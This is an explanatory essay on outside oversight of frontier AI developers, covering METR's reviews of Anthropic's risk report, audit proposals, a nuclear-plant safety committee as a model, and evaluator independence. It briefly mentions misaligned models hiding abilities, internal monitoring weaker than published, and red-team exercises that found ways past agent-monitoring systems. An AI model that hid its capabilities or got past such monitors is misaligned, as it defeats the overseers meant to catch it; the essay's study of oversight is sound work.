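METR wrote its most critical report this autumn without relying on embedded access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They had agreed to the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but the company made no redactions, and they made only minor changes after its feedback.

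A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from misalignment is low. Its reasons include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong.

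Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the argument for safety will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

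The public version left out some of the most useful evidence. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from it, and these led them to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A watchdog that read the public report carefully could still have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

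Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two.

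Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The review also came out 113 days after the date it assessed, when METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

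Evaluators can also attack a company's internal safeguards, which nobody could do from a customer account. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises this year, each lasting three weeks. In the first, a METR employee looked for ways past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both exercises.

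### The proposal for regular audits

The current arrangements depend on what each company is willing to negotiate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims regularly and to a common standard, much as accountants check company accounts. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

A Level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2 auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and consider risks across the whole organisation. Level 3 auditors would rely on even fewer assumptions. Level 4 auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as the next goal for the leading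 ones.

METR's work at Anthropic is probably closer to Level 2 than anything outsiders could do in 2025. OpenAI's pilots each examine a narrower question, and none seems to cover the company's decision-making as a whole. Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need governance records, staff interviews and details of how a company uses its computing power. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update.

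The paper leaves open who should pay. It is simplest for the company to pay its auditor, but the auditor then risks losing a client if it delivers bad news. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

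They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the accounting board, and a similar levy on AI developers could fund audits without letting each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Companies might accept audits to get insurance or government contracts, but no American law currently requires them to give auditors access.

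### The Diablo Canyon committee

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a group of outside experts, has had a standing right to enter an American nuclear plant since 1990. It originated in a dispute over the plant's cost. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had spent more than $5 billion, far above its original estimate, and state officials objected to charging customers for all of it. A 1988 settlement tied PG&E's income from the plant to how much electricity the plant produced. Because this gave the company a reason to keep the reactors running, the settlement also created the committee to oversee safety.

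The committee's three members serve staggered three-year terms. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one. PG&E's customers pay for the committee through their electricity bills, so it doesn't need donations or a new contract with the company.

PG&E must regularly send the committee certain operating reports. Members can inspect the plant every year and visit again when they see a need. In practice, they and their consultants visit many times a year to interview staff and follow up on earlier problems. The committee normally holds three public meetings a year near the plant, where PG&E's managers give presentations and local residents can question what they hear. The committee publishes an annual report with its recommendations and PG&E's written replies.

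The committee can't order PG&E to do anything, and only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down the reactors on radiation safety grounds. Public appointment also doesn't guarantee experts without ties to the industry. Berkeley professor Per Peterson, who served on the committee for many years, also co-founded Kairos Power, which designs reactors. Most American plants have no such committee, and California got this one only because PG&E needed the state's agreement on its costs.

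California had a similar opportunity when it negotiated its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, but that agreement relies on a committee of the OpenAI foundation's own directors. It does not let state officials appoint outside experts, and it does not require the committee to meet in public.

METR's six staff work inside Anthropic and can search its systems themselves, while the Diablo Canyon committee relies on reports and visits. The evaluators can also experiment on a model in ways that would be unsafe with a reactor. But they have no right to stay, no public body appointed them, and there is no regular meeting where people affected by Anthropic's decisions can question them or the company's managers.

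Intervenors in a nuclear case see less of a company's daily work than METR does, but they have more power to challenge the company. They can ask a licensing board to order disclosure, challenge sworn testimony and appeal the result. An embedded evaluator that disagrees with a company can usually only complain to its executives or directors, publish what its contract allows, or leave. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which includes people outside management but belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

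### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

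Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The two have fairly similar daily access, but the evaluators have much less authority. A bank can't send its supervisors home, and they can report problems to an agency with the power to punish it.

METR's record partly answers this question. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and Anthropic has continued to give METR access. METR is funded by donations, though it says AI companies have also given it free access and computing. It therefore has less to lose financially from a harsh review than an auditor paid by the company it reviews. It could still lose its access, which may matter just as much to an organisation that depends on seeing unreleased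 models.

Nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work under pressure. In both of its autumn reviews, METR thought the catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic did not have to choose between its evaluators' advice and an important product. It would be a much harder test if the evaluators found a model too dangerous to use even inside the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. The science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young to have settled methods. If a few people with private access give only their opinions, other researchers can't test the argument or improve the methods.

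METR's disclosures about redactions help because readers can at least see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Giving the same confidential material to a second evaluator would help more, especially if someone other than the company chose that evaluator. The two evaluators could both be wrong even if they agreed, but if they disagreed, the public would see how much their conclusions depended on judgement.

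Embedded evaluators might also crowd out the watchdogs. A company facing an awkward complaint can point out that it already has independent experts working inside it, even if they are studying something else. Donors and skilled researchers may prefer the organisations with access. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to fund a group of the Midas Project's estimated size for about 70 years. Joe Benton also chose METR when he left Anthropic.

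So far the evaluators have probably helped the watchdogs more than they have displaced them. Their reports give campaigners technical findings to quote, and METR's president testified to the Senate in September about the Hugging Face attack. Transluce says embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public oversight. Someone who has no contract with a company still has to ask whether it has published what it promised.

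Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about having it become an evaluator. As the victim of OpenAI's July attack, Hugging Face would bring a different perspective from METR's, but it would still be there at Anthropic's invitation.
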